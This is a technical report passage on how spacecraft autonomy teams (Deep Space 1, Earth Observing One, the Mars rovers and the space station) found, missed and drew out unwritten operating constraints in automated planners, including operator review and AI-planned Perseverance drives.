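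An unwritten constraint could therefore enter the process during the English review, but only if an engineer noticed it was missing from the list. Smith and colleagues acknowledged that the English might not match the logic, and said that engineers needed methods for handling both such mismatches and incomplete requirements.

The planchecker passed or failed each plan and also separated the constraints the plan had exercised from those it satisfied only because they did not apply. Each plan came with a rationale, a record of the constraints the planner had taken into account. Every constraint in the rationale had to match one that the planchecker found relevant, and vice versa. This helped the team find errors in the planchecker as well as in the plans. But neither the rationale nor the planchecker's record could contain a constraint that the model lacked.

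Feather's way of working may have been better suited to finding unstated knowledge than the tool he built. He was not an expert on the planner, and the experts had little time. He would start with a plan that one of them had already approved. If his program found fault with it, he assumed he had misunderstood something, narrowed the problem down and asked the experts a specific question, often by email. An expert can answer such a question quickly, and may explain something they would not have thought to mention. But Feather was mostly learning the planner's notation, so he asked planning experts rather than the people who operated the spacecraft.

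### What the test figures count

The Remote Agent planner's behavior depended on its goals, the spacecraft's starting state, the start time and other inputs, which the testers described with 20 parameters. Each test in one set changed a single value from a case known to produce a valid plan. Another set combined the chosen values so that every pair appeared together in at least one test. The team released new software every six to eight weeks, and the testers then reran all the tests.

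Running and analyzing 289 cases took 5.6 work-weeks, of which the computer runs took only 0.1. The testers spent 3 weeks updating and debugging the cases and tools, largely because the model and the planner's interfaces kept changing. They spent another 1.5 weeks reviewing the results and 1 week filing and closing bug reports. Adding a newly discovered constraint to the model therefore required much more time than the few minutes it might take to write.

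Smith and colleagues counted the bugs found by these designed tests and those found in other ways, such as interface tests and chance discoveries during development:

| Kind of bug | Designed tests | Other means |
|---|---|---|
| The planner found no plan in time | 32 | 1 |
| The plan was incorrect | 42 | 9 |
| The planner's interfaces failed | 28 | 24 |
| The planning engine had a fault | 27 | 30 |

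The designed tests found 42 of the 51 known correctness bugs, or 82 percent, which is a good result for the errors the oracle could recognize. A plan that broke an unlisted limit would have passed, so the table would not count it as incorrect. The nine bugs found by other means are more relevant here, since a person might have found some of them by noticing a problem in a plan that no requirement covered. Smith and colleagues do not report how many were found this way.

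The tests also depended on assumptions about the inputs. The testers assumed that turning the spacecraft would take at most 20 minutes, but a turn could take more than an hour. According to Nayak and colleagues, these longer turns put the planner in situations the tests had never covered. The danger was that the planner would fail to find a plan in time, but the same kind of mistake could hide an unsafe plan if the missing constraint mattered only during long turns.

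### A late rule about the camera

In March 1999, two months before the flight experiment, the Deep Space 1 project was concerned about thermal effects and told the Remote Agent team not to switch off the camera. The six-day scenario involved switching it off three times.

Nayak and colleagues call this a new operating constraint. The engineers may have recognized the thermal problem only after launch, or they may have known about it without realizing that the planner would turn the camera off. Automatic testing would not have found the constraint in either case, because a plan that turned the camera off passed every check the oracle could make.

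The team responded by redesigning the scenario, which already included a simulated fault in which the camera's switch was stuck on. In the new two-day scenario, the fault lasted throughout, so the planner could never turn the camera off. This was a quick, effective fix for a short experiment, but Nayak and colleagues don't mention a matching change to the planner's model. If there was none, a later team that reused the model without the simulated fault would have had to learn about the camera constraint some other way.

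By then the software was hard to change. From January 1999, a board of senior project members voted on every proposed change, because each one could require more testing than the schedule allowed. It rejected 18 of 66 requests, including six of the last ten. The board often preferred to leave a bug in place and restrict the scenario to avoid it. That was sensible so close to the flight, but people then had to remember the restriction whenever they set up the planner.

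Before the flight, subsystem engineers also reviewed execution traces, which are records of what the software did in the expected scenarios. An engineer reading a trace might recognize a dangerous command without having thought beforehand of the rule it broke. This was probably the team's best chance of finding an unwritten constraint late in development. However, the engineers reviewed only the expected scenarios, and a planner is most likely to produce an unfamiliar sequence after something has gone wrong. The team tested those situations mainly on simulators, with automatic checks.

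### The deadlock in flight

The two-day scenario began on 17 May 1999. The first plan was correct, but the planner had taken a different search path than in the ground tests because the spacecraft's file of asteroid targets differed from the one on the ground, which made the planning problem slightly different.

About 20 hours into the experiment, the Remote Agent failed to stop the ion engine when it should have. The fault was in the executive, the program that carried out the plan, and not in the planner. Two of the executive's threads were each waiting for the other because the programmers had left out a critical section, which is protected code that only one thread may enter at a time. The timing that caused this deadlock had never occurred in ground testing, despite thousands of chances. The spacecraft remained healthy, and operators stopped the experiment.

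The fault was in the executive's code, so adding a constraint to the planner's model would not have fixed it. It still resembles a missing planning constraint, because both allow an interaction that someone should have ruled out.

The team designed and tested a six-hour scenario overnight and flew it that Friday to complete its objectives. Smith and colleagues report that the planner showed no faults in flight, but that they had no objective measure of its reliability. A little over a day of operation, in scenarios chosen partly to avoid known problems, is weak evidence that the model was complete.

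### Starting from a working satellite

The Earth Observing One team could compare its model with real operations. *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent*, by Cichy, Chien and colleagues, describes how the team modeled one type of goal at a time, beginning with instrument calibrations and moving on to observations, downlinks and pointing. For each goal, the team used documents and reports of past observations to work out which activities the satellite needed to perform. It then searched the formal operations procedures for limits on those activities, such as Hyperion's 19-minute limit and a 60-minute limit for the satellite's other main imager.

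The operations team also supplied spreadsheets of timing constraints, such as when a downlink activity should start relative to when the ground station acquired or lost the signal. The spreadsheets may have included some constraints that had previously been unwritten habits if the operators wrote any of the entries specially for the modelers, but Cichy and colleagues do not say whether they did.

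The team then read the documents describing the satellite's fault monitors, onboard programs that respond when a reading crosses a threshold. They reasoned that acceptable operations should not trigger a monitor, so each threshold could suggest a constraint for the planner, even if the operating procedures did not mention it. This method works only where an engineer has foreseen the hazard and programmed a monitor for it. It may also give a looser limit than the one operators follow, since they may stay well away from the threshold.

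The builders deliberately left some knowledge with the operators. JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report* explains that the ground team continued to manage the momentum of Earth Observing One's reaction wheels, the spinning wheels that help turn the satellite. The job was complicated because the satellite had three wheels rather than four. Leaving it to the ground team meant that the modelers did not have to extract and encode everything the team knew.

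### When two commands come in a different order

After building a model, the team gave the planner past requests from scientists and compared its command sequences with those the ground team had flown. A difference in the order of two commands could reveal an overlooked constraint on one or both of them.

Suppose the ground team always stops the instruments before it stops the data recorder. If the model doesn't constrain their order, the planner may stop the recorder first. The modeler sees the difference and asks the operators about it. They may say that the order is only a habit, or that stopping the recorder early loses data. In the second case, the modeler has found a constraint without relying on anyone to think of it unprompted.

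The satellite's telemetry could supply the timing. The modelers lined up the old commands with the changes in the satellite's state that followed them, and could also feed the recorded results into a ground copy of the autonomy software. The finished constraint would look like this, where d is the necessary delay:

> for every x and y: StopInstruments(x) and StopRecorder(y) in the same observation → y comes at least d seconds after x

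The delay mattered in flight. On 11 August 2004, the software stopped the recorder a couple of seconds before the instruments stopped. The executive had a rule against this, but the planner had scheduled the two commands so close together that the executive's information about the instruments was out of date. As a result, the rule did not block the command to stop the recorder. The team fixed the problem by making the planner schedule that command later. They could not have found the right delay just by comparing the order of commands on paper.

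Agreement between the planner and the ground team is weaker evidence than disagreement. Planners usually follow fixed rules, so if the model leaves the order of two commands open, a planner may choose the same order every time for reasons unrelated to safety. Ten matches with the ground team's order may therefore be little better evidence than one. They would be stronger evidence if the planner chose at random, because it would then match ten times in a row only once in 1,024 trials.

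The comparison would also have missed the unwritten rule in the earlier invented example, in which operators leave Hyperion off for an hour between sessions. Past requests were always for targets far apart, so the planner, given the same requests, would leave the same gaps with or without the rule in its model. The difference would appear only when somebody asked for two targets close together, and then there would be no flown sequence to compare with the plan.

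### Reviews by operators and subsystem experts

Staff from several parts of the operations team, including those responsible for guidance and the instruments, reviewed the sequence comparisons. Spacecraft engineers and operators also went through the models together in a tabletop review. Cichy and colleagues write that the reviewers used their experience to verify that the models contained no incorrect parameters or assumptions.

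That claim was too strong. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the mistaken transceiver constraint that blocked a downlink in July 2004 had passed validation. If experienced operators could overlook an incorrect constraint in the model, they could presumably overlook a missing one too.

For the safety review, experts on each subsystem studied a description of the software and the commands it could send, then listed the ways the software might damage the satellite. For each hazard, the team considered safeguards in ground operations, the planner, the executive and the flight software, and implemented every one it could with reasonable effort.

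One hazard was exposing the instruments to the Sun. The satellite's instruments normally look down at Earth, but a turn could point them elsewhere while their covers were open. The team responded with these safeguards:

| Where | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| Ground operations | Check the satellite's orientation whenever the covers are open |
| Planner | Schedule turns only when the covers are closed |
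| Executive | Refuse to begin a turn if the covers are open |
| Flight software | Put the satellite in a safe state if the covers are open and it points near the Sun |

To help produce this table, an expert would need to know only that sunlight can damage the instruments and that the software can both open the covers and turn the satellite. The expert would not have to remember any existing rule about covers, which is an advantage over asking people to list the constraints they follow. The result still depends on how the expert describes the hazard, as with the overheating safeguards that limited only the length of a single session.

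### Checks generated from the planner's model

The executive rechecked many constraints just before it sent a command. A constraint written separately for the planner and the executive could differ between the two, so the team generated some of the executive's checks from the planner's model. For example, the satellite's recorder could hold 63 files. The planner reserved the files a new recording would need, and a generated check confirmed that they were still available before the recording began.

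These checks protect against changes that occur after the planner has made its plan. On 1 April 2004, the executive received a report that an image-processing step had failed. The planner had already committed to the next step, which depended on the first, but the executive did not start it. A timing bug had made a successful step look like a failure, but the executive's response was correct given the report it received.

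If a constraint in the planner's model is wrong, the check generated from it will be wrong too. Cichy and colleagues give an example from the calibration of the Hyperion instrument. According to the code comments and the accompanying text, the instrument's cover must be open, but the planner's model and the generated check both require it to be "closed". This may be only a slip in the published example, and nothing suggests that it caused a problem in flight. But the planner and the executive would agree with each other even if "closed" was wrong.

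The executive did not always have time to check, either. The satellite's data reached it at varying rates, and the team omitted several checks for commands that had to go out at a precise moment. JPL acknowledges that the executive sent those commands much as the original flight software would have.

The team wrote another program, the safety monitor, without consulting the planner's or the executive's model. It checked the commands that the software issued during tests for violations of the safety and operations constraints. Writing it separately was a good way to catch mistakes in the models' code. However, its constraints came from the same safety and model reviews, so it was not an independent way to find missing ones.

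A simulator called Virtual Satellite was more independent, because its developers worked separately from the autonomy team and it covered systems and resources that neither the planner nor the executive modeled. It could therefore show effects of a plan that the planner had not predicted. But it ran only in real time and only on the few flight testbeds. In the first six months of validation, the team simulated more than six years of autonomous operations, mostly on ordinary workstations. To clear a new version for flight, the team required a year of simulated operations on the workstations without an identified failure, but only a week on the testbeds.

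### What went wrong in flight

By July 2005 the satellite had experienced about 25 anomalies involving the new software, four of which cost it observations. JPL describes 14 of the 25, and Tran and colleagues describe one more. Neither source sorts them by whether the planner lacked a constraint, but their explanations make a rough classification possible:

| Main cause | Anomalies | Example |
|---|---|---|
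| The planner's model lacked a limit | 2 | Two images had the same file number |
| A constraint was wrong or too strict | 2 | The planner dropped a ground contact |
| The planner mishandled overlapping observations | 2 | The satellite lost 11 observations |
| Other software had a bug or timing problem | 7 | A task did not get enough processor time |
| People made an error when preparing or uploading goals | 2 | Two procedures used different memory addresses |

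JPL classes both cases of overlapping observations as modeling errors. The table separates them because the team fixed them by changing the scheduling algorithm.

One of the two cases in the top row is the recorder that stopped too early. The other occurred on 6 December 2004. Every image needed a file number that remained unique until the satellite cleared its recorder. Mission planners assigned these numbers by hand and gave two consecutive images the same one. The onboard planner accepted the duplicate number, and the satellite could not record the second image.

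People already knew the rule about file numbers, but the onboard planner could not represent it because the team had left out a software module to save space and reduce risk. The team later added a check for duplicates to the ground program that prepared the planner's goals. People also knew the rule about the recorder, and the executive had a version of it, but the planner lacked a long enough delay. Neither case fits the definition of an unwritten constraint, although operators may have been leaving a suitable delay in their own sequences without thinking about it.

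Two of the software problems come closer to an unknown constraint. In April 2004, the processor that ran the autonomy software reset itself after an internal buffer overflowed. Its original programmers had made the buffer too small because they never expected the processor to send so many commands. Normal operations had stayed within this limit for years because the commands came from a different processor. In November 2003, the new software kept a memory-checking task from running every eight seconds as required, which also caused a reset. If these count as missing constraints, the total rises from two to four of the 15. But they limited how the new software could use the processor rather than the activities in a plan.

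In June 2005 the executive's rule about turning with the covers open protected the satellite from a planner failure that the hazard table did not describe. While resolving a conflict between two observations, the planner scheduled an activity to open the instrument covers but none to close them. It later sent the executive a command to point the satellite back at Earth. The executive found the covers open and closed them before it allowed the turn.

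None of the accounts mentions damage to the satellite. This lack of reported damage is more informative than the Remote Agent's short flight, because the software had taken more than 3,000 images by August 2005. However, the 15 detailed cases include only those that somebody noticed and chose to describe.

### Which steps could reveal an unwritten constraint?

Some of the two teams' methods used a person's judgment or a record of past behavior, so they could have revealed an undocumented constraint. Others could only show whether the software obeyed constraints that someone had already supplied.

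| Method | Used on | Could it reveal an unwritten constraint? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading procedures and fault monitors | Earth Observing One | No, though it could find a written limit that the model lacked |
| Reviewing requirements or the model | Both | Yes, if a reviewer noticed the omission |
| Comparing plans with flown sequences | Earth Observing One | Yes, if the planner departed from the operators' habit |
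| Reading execution traces | Deep Space 1 | Yes, if the trace contained the dangerous combination |
| Analyzing hazards by subsystem | Earth Observing One | Yes, if an expert recognized the hazard |
| Checking plans with an oracle or safety monitor | Both | No |
| Generating execution checks from the model | Earth Observing One | No |

Earth Observing One's team had better methods, largely because people already knew how to operate its satellite. The Remote Agent's engineers designed their scenarios before Deep Space 1 had flown any sequences. A team that intends to use a planner from a mission's first day in space will be in the same position. It can analyze hazards and show engineers sample plans, but it can't compare those plans with operators' habits, because the operators won't have formed any yet.

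Sequence comparison and hazard analysis partly cover each other's weaknesses. If the planner breaks a habit that no expert would have thought to mention, the comparison can reveal it. Hazard analysis depends on an expert seeing the danger, but it can cover situations that have never occurred. Both methods could miss the invented hour between Hyperion sessions.

Smith and colleagues counted bugs by type of test, and JPL described anomalies by cause, but neither team published how many constraints came from a spreadsheet, a difference in command order or a remark at a tabletop review. The ranking is therefore based on how the methods work, without measured success rates. A future team could collect this data with little effort by noting, each time it adds a constraint to the model, which step revealed it and whether a document already contained it.

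## What do operators add when they review or edit the plan?

Many automated planners only propose a plan. Operators review, edit and approve it before the spacecraft receives any commands, so they can apply limits that the model lacks. If they did this reliably, missing constraints would matter much less. On the Mars rovers and the space station, operators have added a great deal to automated plans, but the published accounts mostly describe them adding preferences and information about current conditions. None of them describes a reviewer stopping a plan because it broke an unwritten safety limit.

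### A planner that enforced flight rules during editing

NASA's Spirit and Opportunity rovers landed on Mars in January 2004, and each needed a new plan every Martian day. Scientists requested more observations than a rover could make, to avoid wasting its time or energy. An engineer called the Tactical Activity Planner then fitted as many as possible into the day using MAPGEN, a ground-based planning program.

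MAPGEN combined two older programs. APGEN, a plan editor from JPL, let people place activities on a timeline and told them afterwards about any violations. EUROPA, a constraint-based planner from NASA Ames, enforced the constraints while people were editing. In *MAPGEN*, Ai-Chang, Bresina and colleagues give the example of a picture that the rover must take between 10:10 and 10:30. With APGEN alone, the engineer could put the picture at 11:00 and would then get a warning. MAPGEN would not let the engineer drag it past 10:30.

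Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, explain how this worked. The program treated the start and end of each activity as variables and turned most rules about timing into limits on the difference between two of them. A rule that a heater must start at least 25 minutes before a picture, for example, would become:

> start of picture − start of heating ≥ 25 minutes

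A computer can quickly check a network of such limits and work out the earliest and latest permitted time for each activity. The plan on the screen was therefore one of a set of valid plans. When the engineer moved an activity within its permitted range, the program adjusted the others as little as possible to produce another valid plan.

Some flight rules don't fit this form. For example, the rover must not move its arm while driving, so one activity must end before the other starts. The planner picked an order and enforced it with what Bresina and colleagues call an expedient constraint. If the engineer dragged the drive towards the arm movement, the drive pushed the arm movement along. To swap the two, the engineer used a "super-move", which suspended the constraint until they put the activity down.

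Because moving one activity could shift others, an edit could also break an unwritten constraint elsewhere in the plan. Suppose an engineer always left 40 minutes between a drive and a certain measurement to let the dust settle, but the model had no rule requiring it. A later edit could close the gap. MAPGEN gave some protection against this because it kept the plan as close as it could to the engineer's latest arrangement. The gap would probably remain until it conflicted with a constraint in the model.

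### Constraints for a single day

MAPGEN's model contained general rules, such as one requiring the rover's computer to be on during every drive. But each day's plan also had its own constraints. The drive to a particular rock might have to finish by 13:30, or two measurements might have to happen within ten minutes of each other. These depended on what the scientists wanted to learn that day, so the modelers could not list them in advance.

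APGEN had no good way to enter these constraints. It stored each activity at a specific time and did not record relations between activities, so the developers built a separate tool, the Constraint Editor, in which users could add, change or delete constraints on the day's activities and pass them to MAPGEN.

An operator who noticed a missing limit on the order or timing of activities could use this tool to make the planner enforce it without waiting for a modeler. However, the new constraint applied only to the activities the operator had selected. If it was a general safety limit, somebody had to remember to enter it again the next day or get it added to the model. Bresina and colleagues report that the mission's change-control process often kept them from fixing MAPGEN's shortcomings, and it may also have slowed changes to the model.

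### Why operators rarely used "plan all"

MAPGEN could also plan a whole day by itself. Its plans satisfied the encoded rules and included nearly as many observations as possible, but operators rarely used the feature. The Tactical Activity Planner had to defend the plan against criticism from scientists and mission specialists at an approval meeting, and the automatic plans had no structure that was easy to explain. They also tended to do poorly on preferences missing from the model.

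MAPGEN's language could not express some of these preferences. Scientists could require a spectrometer reading between 10:00 and 15:00 but could not ask for it as close to noon as possible. Other preferences were harder to define in any language, such as which observations would be least painful to cut, what pattern of power use was acceptable, and how difficult a plan would be to turn into commands. Bresina and colleagues concluded that it was infeasible to encode everything that made a plan good.

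At least one of these preferences mattered for safety. The rover's battery had a minimum charge, but operators preferred to finish the day well above it. A planner given only the minimum can produce valid plans that drain the battery to that level every day, leaving no margin if a drive uses more energy than expected.

Operators usually chose a few observations, asked MAPGEN to add them, and looked at the result before choosing more. They could also suggest a time for a single activity. They therefore applied much of their judgment while building the plan, before the approval meeting. If operators only reviewed a finished plan, they would lose many of these chances to notice a problem.

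Operators avoided "plan all", which is good evidence that the model lacked things they cared about. But Bresina and colleagues give no example of an omission that endangered a rover, and most of those they describe made plans worse or harder to explain. MAPGEN was also successful. Bresina and Morris (2007) report in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations* that the mission was still using it after more than two years, and that lessons from it had influenced the planning software for the next Mars rover.

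### The space station's solar arrays

Ten motorized joints turn the International Space Station's eight solar arrays. Pointing an array at the Sun gives the most power, but it can expose the array to thruster exhaust or put too much load on a joint. Flight controllers used to need about four weeks to plan four weeks of array positions by hand. *Planning and Monitoring Solar Array Operations on the ISS* describes the Solar Array Constraint Engine (SACE), a planner that Reddy, Ai-Chang and colleagues built to help the controllers.

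Many of the constraints were already in certified procedures, but in a form a planner could not use. Controllers used one procedure to determine whether each joint should track the Sun, hold its position or lock. It had about forty lines of if-then-else instructions, and later lines could overwrite earlier answers. The developers had to work out what the instructions implied and restate this as separate constraints that did not depend on the order of the steps.

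The software's developers held two conference calls a week with the controllers and periodically visited mission control to watch them work. They also kept the software usable at every stage so the controllers could try it and comment. The first version monitored the arrays and found good positions for one situation at a time. The developers added planning over longer periods later, because the controllers wanted to gain confidence in the software first.

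The controllers' preferences were easier to encode than MAPGEN's, because the procedures ranked them. For each pair of joint angles, tables gave a color (red, yellow or green) for power, structural load, contamination and the shadowing of the struts that hold the array taut. The developers converted the rankings into costs. Frank (2013), in *Planning Solar Array Operations on the International Space Station*, explains one of the trade-offs. Controllers would rather have yellow power and green contamination than the reverse, so if w is the cost of a color:

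> w(green power) + w(yellow contamination) ≥ w(yellow power) + w(green contamination) + 1

A solver found 12 penalties, one for each color in each type of table, that satisfied all such inequalities. The planner then searched for the position with the lowest penalty. These preferences were still incomplete. Frank's *ICKEPS 2012 Challenge Domain* (2012), a specification of the problem for a modeling competition, gives no explicit criterion for comparing complete plans and needs an extra scoring rule to break ties between some combinations of positions.

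Several constraints changed or appeared during the two years of development. Some that the developers had expected to be simple tables required complex calculations. Shadowing may have been one of these, since the danger depends on how long each strut has been in shade, and the planner could check it only after completing a draft plan. The developers had also assumed that they could choose each array's position separately, but at some Sun angles the outer arrays shade the inner ones. Accounting for this raised the planning time from about half an hour to several hours. Then metal shavings were found in one of the large joints, so controllers needed to turn it as little as possible.

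Reddy and colleagues don't say whether controllers spotted any of these problems in a draft plan. The shavings were a new hardware fault, which someone had to report with or without a plan to review. The developers credit the project's success mainly to their close work with the controllers. Their account supports regular contact with users but doesn't show how much the draft plans contributed. According to Frank, controllers were using SACE to monitor the arrays in 2013, but NASA was still certifying SACE's planning functions.

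### Perseverance and plans that change after review

Perseverance's operators review a predicted schedule before they send a plan to the rover, but the onboard planner can change the schedule afterwards. The mission introduced this arrangement gradually. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) lists seven tabletop exercises between April and September 2023. Perseverance's staff practiced building plans in these exercises, whereas engineers in the tabletop reviews for Earth Observing One had read through a model. The staff also rehearsed in August with a test rover on Earth. The planner's first release kept activities in the order people had chosen and changed only their times. A later release could also reorder activities and add optional ones when time and energy allowed.

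Some hardware limits did not suit a flexible planner, so the team had to handle them specially. Turning the sample-handling arm's heater on or off puts extra mechanical load on the arm, which can trip fault protection or damage hardware. The team therefore had to keep the rover awake through several activities in a row, which the planner would not otherwise have done. Engineers had already recorded the problem in a numbered report, so the constraint was written down, but people still had to work it into the plans.

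By 29 January 2025, the mission had used the new system for 257 planning cycles and filed 25 incident reports about it, none serious enough to end its use. Six of the reports concerned failed activities. Waldram traces about half of these failures to flaws in the information on how activities depend on heating. New scripts produce much of that information, and people have to review the output by hand, which Waldram describes as prone to operator error. The team has responded by building more automatic checks into the ground tools.

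The reports also provide evidence for checking plans on the ground. Far more of them concerned problems the team caught before sending a plan, sometimes in simulation, than problems on the rover. Waldram does not separate the problems that people noticed from those that software flagged.

Optional activities make the review harder. The rover once filmed dust devils two hours earlier than planned, which delighted a scientist because it was a better time to see them. The operators had approved limits on when the planner could move the activity, but they had not reviewed that particular schedule. To find every dangerous combination, a reviewer would have to consider every schedule the limits allow. Eight optional activities that can each run or not could produce 256 combinations, even before considering their timing.

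### What people changed in the AI-planned drives

Perseverance drove 210 meters on 8 December 2025 and 246 meters on 10 December along routes planned by Claude, Anthropic's AI model (JPL, *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, 2026). Human drivers normally choose the waypoints that make up a route. For these drives, Claude chose them after using orbital images and slope data to identify hazards such as boulders and sand ripples.

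Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that JPL's engineers first gave the model data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude then built the route from ten-meter segments, critiqued it and revised it. Engineers don't have to turn each lesson into a formal constraint to supply experience this way, so it could in principle include limits that a domain model would leave out. But neither account lists the material, and any limit that drivers don't think to mention will be missing from an AI model's briefing too.

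JPL ran the drive commands through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables. Engineers also reviewed Claude's routes and found that they needed only minor changes. In one narrow corridor, images from the rover's own cameras showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly, and the drivers divided that part of the route more precisely than Claude had. Sand can end a mission, as it did for Spirit, which drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out.

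According to Anthropic, Claude did not have those ground-level images. JPL says the AI used the same imagery and data as human planners, but this may refer only to the orbital data. If Anthropic is right, the drivers did better at the ripples at least partly because they had better information, and the model might not have needed correcting if it had been given the images. This is still the clearest published case of reviewers improving a machine's plan for a spacecraft, but neither Anthropic nor JPL says whether the simulation had flagged the corridor or whether the original route would have been dangerous.

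### JPL's cycle for capturing intent and updating models

JPL spent two years studying how ground teams could work with planners on distant spacecraft. Castano, Rossi and colleagues (2023), in *Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft*, propose a cycle that begins when scientists and engineers enter their goals and priorities. Software then simulates the plan many times, varying factors such as how long activities take and what the spacecraft encounters. The team reviews the range of outcomes and, if necessary, changes the goals and runs the simulations again. Once the spacecraft has carried out the plan, the team works out what it did and why. Vaquero, Rossi and colleagues (2022), in *A Knowledge Engineering Framework for Mission Operations of Increasingly Autonomous Spacecraft*, include a final step in which the team uses data from the spacecraft to correct its goals and models.

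Showing people simulations of many possible outcomes makes it easier to review a plan that can change on board. It may also bring out knowledge they would not have volunteered. Vaquero and colleagues note that the relations between a mission's goals usually emerge in team discussions, as Vertesi's studies of rover teams might suggest, and that people may be unable to state formally what they want. Simulations, like Deep Space 1's execution traces, may let people recognize a danger they had not thought to list.

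JPL tried out the cycle in a multi-day exercise in which spacecraft operators used mock-ups of the software to run an imaginary mission to Neptune and its moon Triton. Castano and colleagues report that the operators could command the spacecraft effectively and interpret its decisions with confidence. But the exercise tested whether people could use the tools, and there is no reported count of missing constraints that the operators found.

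The cycle can also miss a flaw in the model when a review succeeds. Suppose an operator sees two observations too close together in a simulation and changes the goals to move them apart. The spacecraft then behaves as predicted, so comparing predictions with data gives the team no reason to update the model. To avoid this, the team would need to record why people changed the goals as well as what the spacecraft measured.

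Vaquero and colleagues also propose a "modeling consistency lead", an engineer who approves each change to the models used to estimate the spacecraft's state and makes sure the owners of related models update them to match. Extending that role to the planner's model would give operators someone to tell when they correct a plan.

### Can review make up for a missing constraint?

Reviewers have limited time. The Spirit and Opportunity teams had 19.5 hours to analyze each day's data, agree on a plan and prepare the commands. In early tests of MAPGEN, the rovers' planning program, operators found a fully automatic plan too difficult to analyze under this pressure. The program's explanations of why an activity would not fit did not help much, because they could involve hundreds of constraints. Bresina and colleagues found ways to shorten the explanations by a factor of about ten, which would still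 leave dozens of constraints in the worst cases. Perseverance's team aimed to plan each cycle in five hours but was averaging six and a half.

Trust in the planner could make reviewers less careful, though none of these studies measured whether it did. On Perseverance, according to Waldram, trust grew as operators got used to the system, developers checked how the ground model encoded constraints, and the rover saved time and energy. The team's main strategic priority then was to lift the first release's restrictions, which had limited how unusual a plan could be. The reviewers' good experience therefore came partly from plans that were easier to review than later ones.

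Reviewers also need to know the relevant limit, or at least enough about the hardware to see the danger. The Perseverance mission created a temporary role for an expert on the onboard planner, who sat in on planning for about six months before other engineers took over the work. This helped staff understand what the planner would do. But an expert on the planner may not remember an old heater fault, and the engineer who does may be off shift when the plan comes up for approval.

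Even good reviewers will miss some errors if they have to catch the same one repeatedly. Suppose a missing constraint makes 20 of every 1,000 plans unsafe, and reviewers notice the problem 90 percent of the time. If they fix only the plan in front of them, two unsafe plans will get through on average. If a modeler instead adds the constraint correctly and immediately after the first catch, only violations before that catch can get through, and the average falls to (1 − 0.9)/0.9, or about 0.11.

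MAPGEN's Constraint Editor made it easy to correct one day's plan, but the correction did not automatically carry over to the next. SACE's developers put the limit on the damaged joint into the software, with only minor changes to the user interface, so controllers did not have to catch the same mistake in every new plan.

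## Can unwritten constraints be drawn out of people, documents and past commands?

When operators correct a plan, they reveal a constraint only after the planner has broken it. To find constraints earlier, a modeler can question the operators, extract rules from documents, or look for patterns in past commands.

### Going through a procedure with its author

NASA's written procedures are instructions for trained people and leave out much of what a planner needs. Boddy and Bonasso, in *Planning for Human Execution of Procedures Using ANML*, modeled a six-hour spacewalk in which astronauts replaced a power converter on the International Space Station. The procedures contained little or nothing about how long each activity took, what it was for or what had to be true before it began, so they discussed each step with the responsible flight controller and rewrote the procedures to include this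 information.

The procedure for leaving the airlock, for example, has four steps: open the thermal cover, go out, attach a safety tether and check it. The discussions added the usual duration, four minutes, and the condition that a tether must be free outside. An astronaut would look for a free tether anyway, but a planner without this condition could schedule the exit when every tether was in use.

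The work produced 78 sub-procedures, 61 for the spacewalkers and 17 for the controllers of the station's power and cooling. The count doesn't show how many of the conditions on these activities had been unwritten.

Bonasso and Boddy (2010), in *Eliciting Planning Information from Subject Matter Experts*, then designed software that would put such questions to the authors of procedures, who knew little about automated planning. In their example, an astronaut unbolts an external light and stows it in a bag. The software asks, in effect:

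1. What is the purpose of this procedure? (To move an object into the bag.)
2. Does it need any tools? (A power grip tool.)
3. Should the astronaut already have anything? (The bag and the tool.)
4. Who and what must be in the same place? (The astronaut and the object.)
5. Can you be more specific about any of the items? (The object is a particular kind of light.)
6. Will the bag contain anything afterwards? (The light.)
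7. How long does the procedure take? (12 minutes.)

The author adds a short description in English, and the software converts the answers into an action that a planner can use.

Bonasso and Boddy deliberately asked narrow questions about location, possession and containment, rather than asking what conditions the procedure needed in general. With a narrow question, the procedure's author only has to recognize a condition. But questions limited to these three topics would never prompt anyone to mention that an instrument has to cool down. Bonasso and Boddy expected the fixed questions to become too restrictive as their models grew. Their first design also assumed every condition had to hold at the start, so it could not have captured the station's rule that amateur radios stay off throughout a spacewalk. They were still programming the tool and had no results on how many constraints it recovered.

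The questions also depend on somebody having already described the procedures and the objects in them. This took Bonasso and Boddy a year for their spacewalk domain. In *Ontological Models To Support Planning Operations*, Bonasso, Boddy and colleagues estimate that writing the planning actions was only about 20 percent of the modeling work for one domain.

### A modeling language for operators

JPL took another approach with ASPEN, a planning system with a modeling language meant for operators to use themselves. Sherwood, Govindjee and colleagues explain in *Using ASPEN to Automate EO-1 Activity Planning* that a model consists mainly of activities, resources and states. An activity can have a range of durations and required timing relative to other activities. In one example, taking an image lasts 1 to 60 seconds, must start 100 to 300 seconds after the solar array finishes changing mode,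 and reserves the processor and 80 units of power. A resource might be a camera that only one activity can use at a time, power that several activities can share, or fuel that runs out. A state records, for instance, whether a cover is open or closed and which changes between the two are allowed.

Before Earth Observing One launched, Sherwood, an engineer with no knowledge of the software's algorithms, wrote a model of the satellite in three weeks, in about 700 lines. A similar model for another mission took less than two days. These times suggest that the modeling language was easy to learn, although Sherwood worked at JPL and was reporting on his own project. They do not show how complete the models were.

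If operators can read and write the model, an expert can add a constraint without relying on a programmer to understand it. That would have helped on SOHO, where the two people who knew the design best could not read the language of the command sequences. But operators still have to think of the constraint, and the modeling language must be able to express it. The version Sherwood used could not easily express how the solar array and batteries shared the load as the satellite passed in and out of sunlight.

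### Interviews about particular incidents

An interviewer can also ask about events instead of rules. The psychologist John Flanagan described this method, the critical-incident technique, in 1954. The interviewer asks for a specific occasion when someone's action made a difference, then reconstructs what happened, what the person noticed and what they did about it.

To find constraints missing from a planning model, a good first question would be when the operator last stopped or changed a plan that had passed its checks. The interviewer could then ask what looked wrong, what might have happened if the operator hadn't stepped in, and whether a newcomer would have noticed the problem. Together they would then try to write a rule that would have stopped the plan, and test it on a few other plans. These questions might have worked well with the flight controller who had doubts about the water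 in an astronaut's helmet and could easily describe them afterwards.

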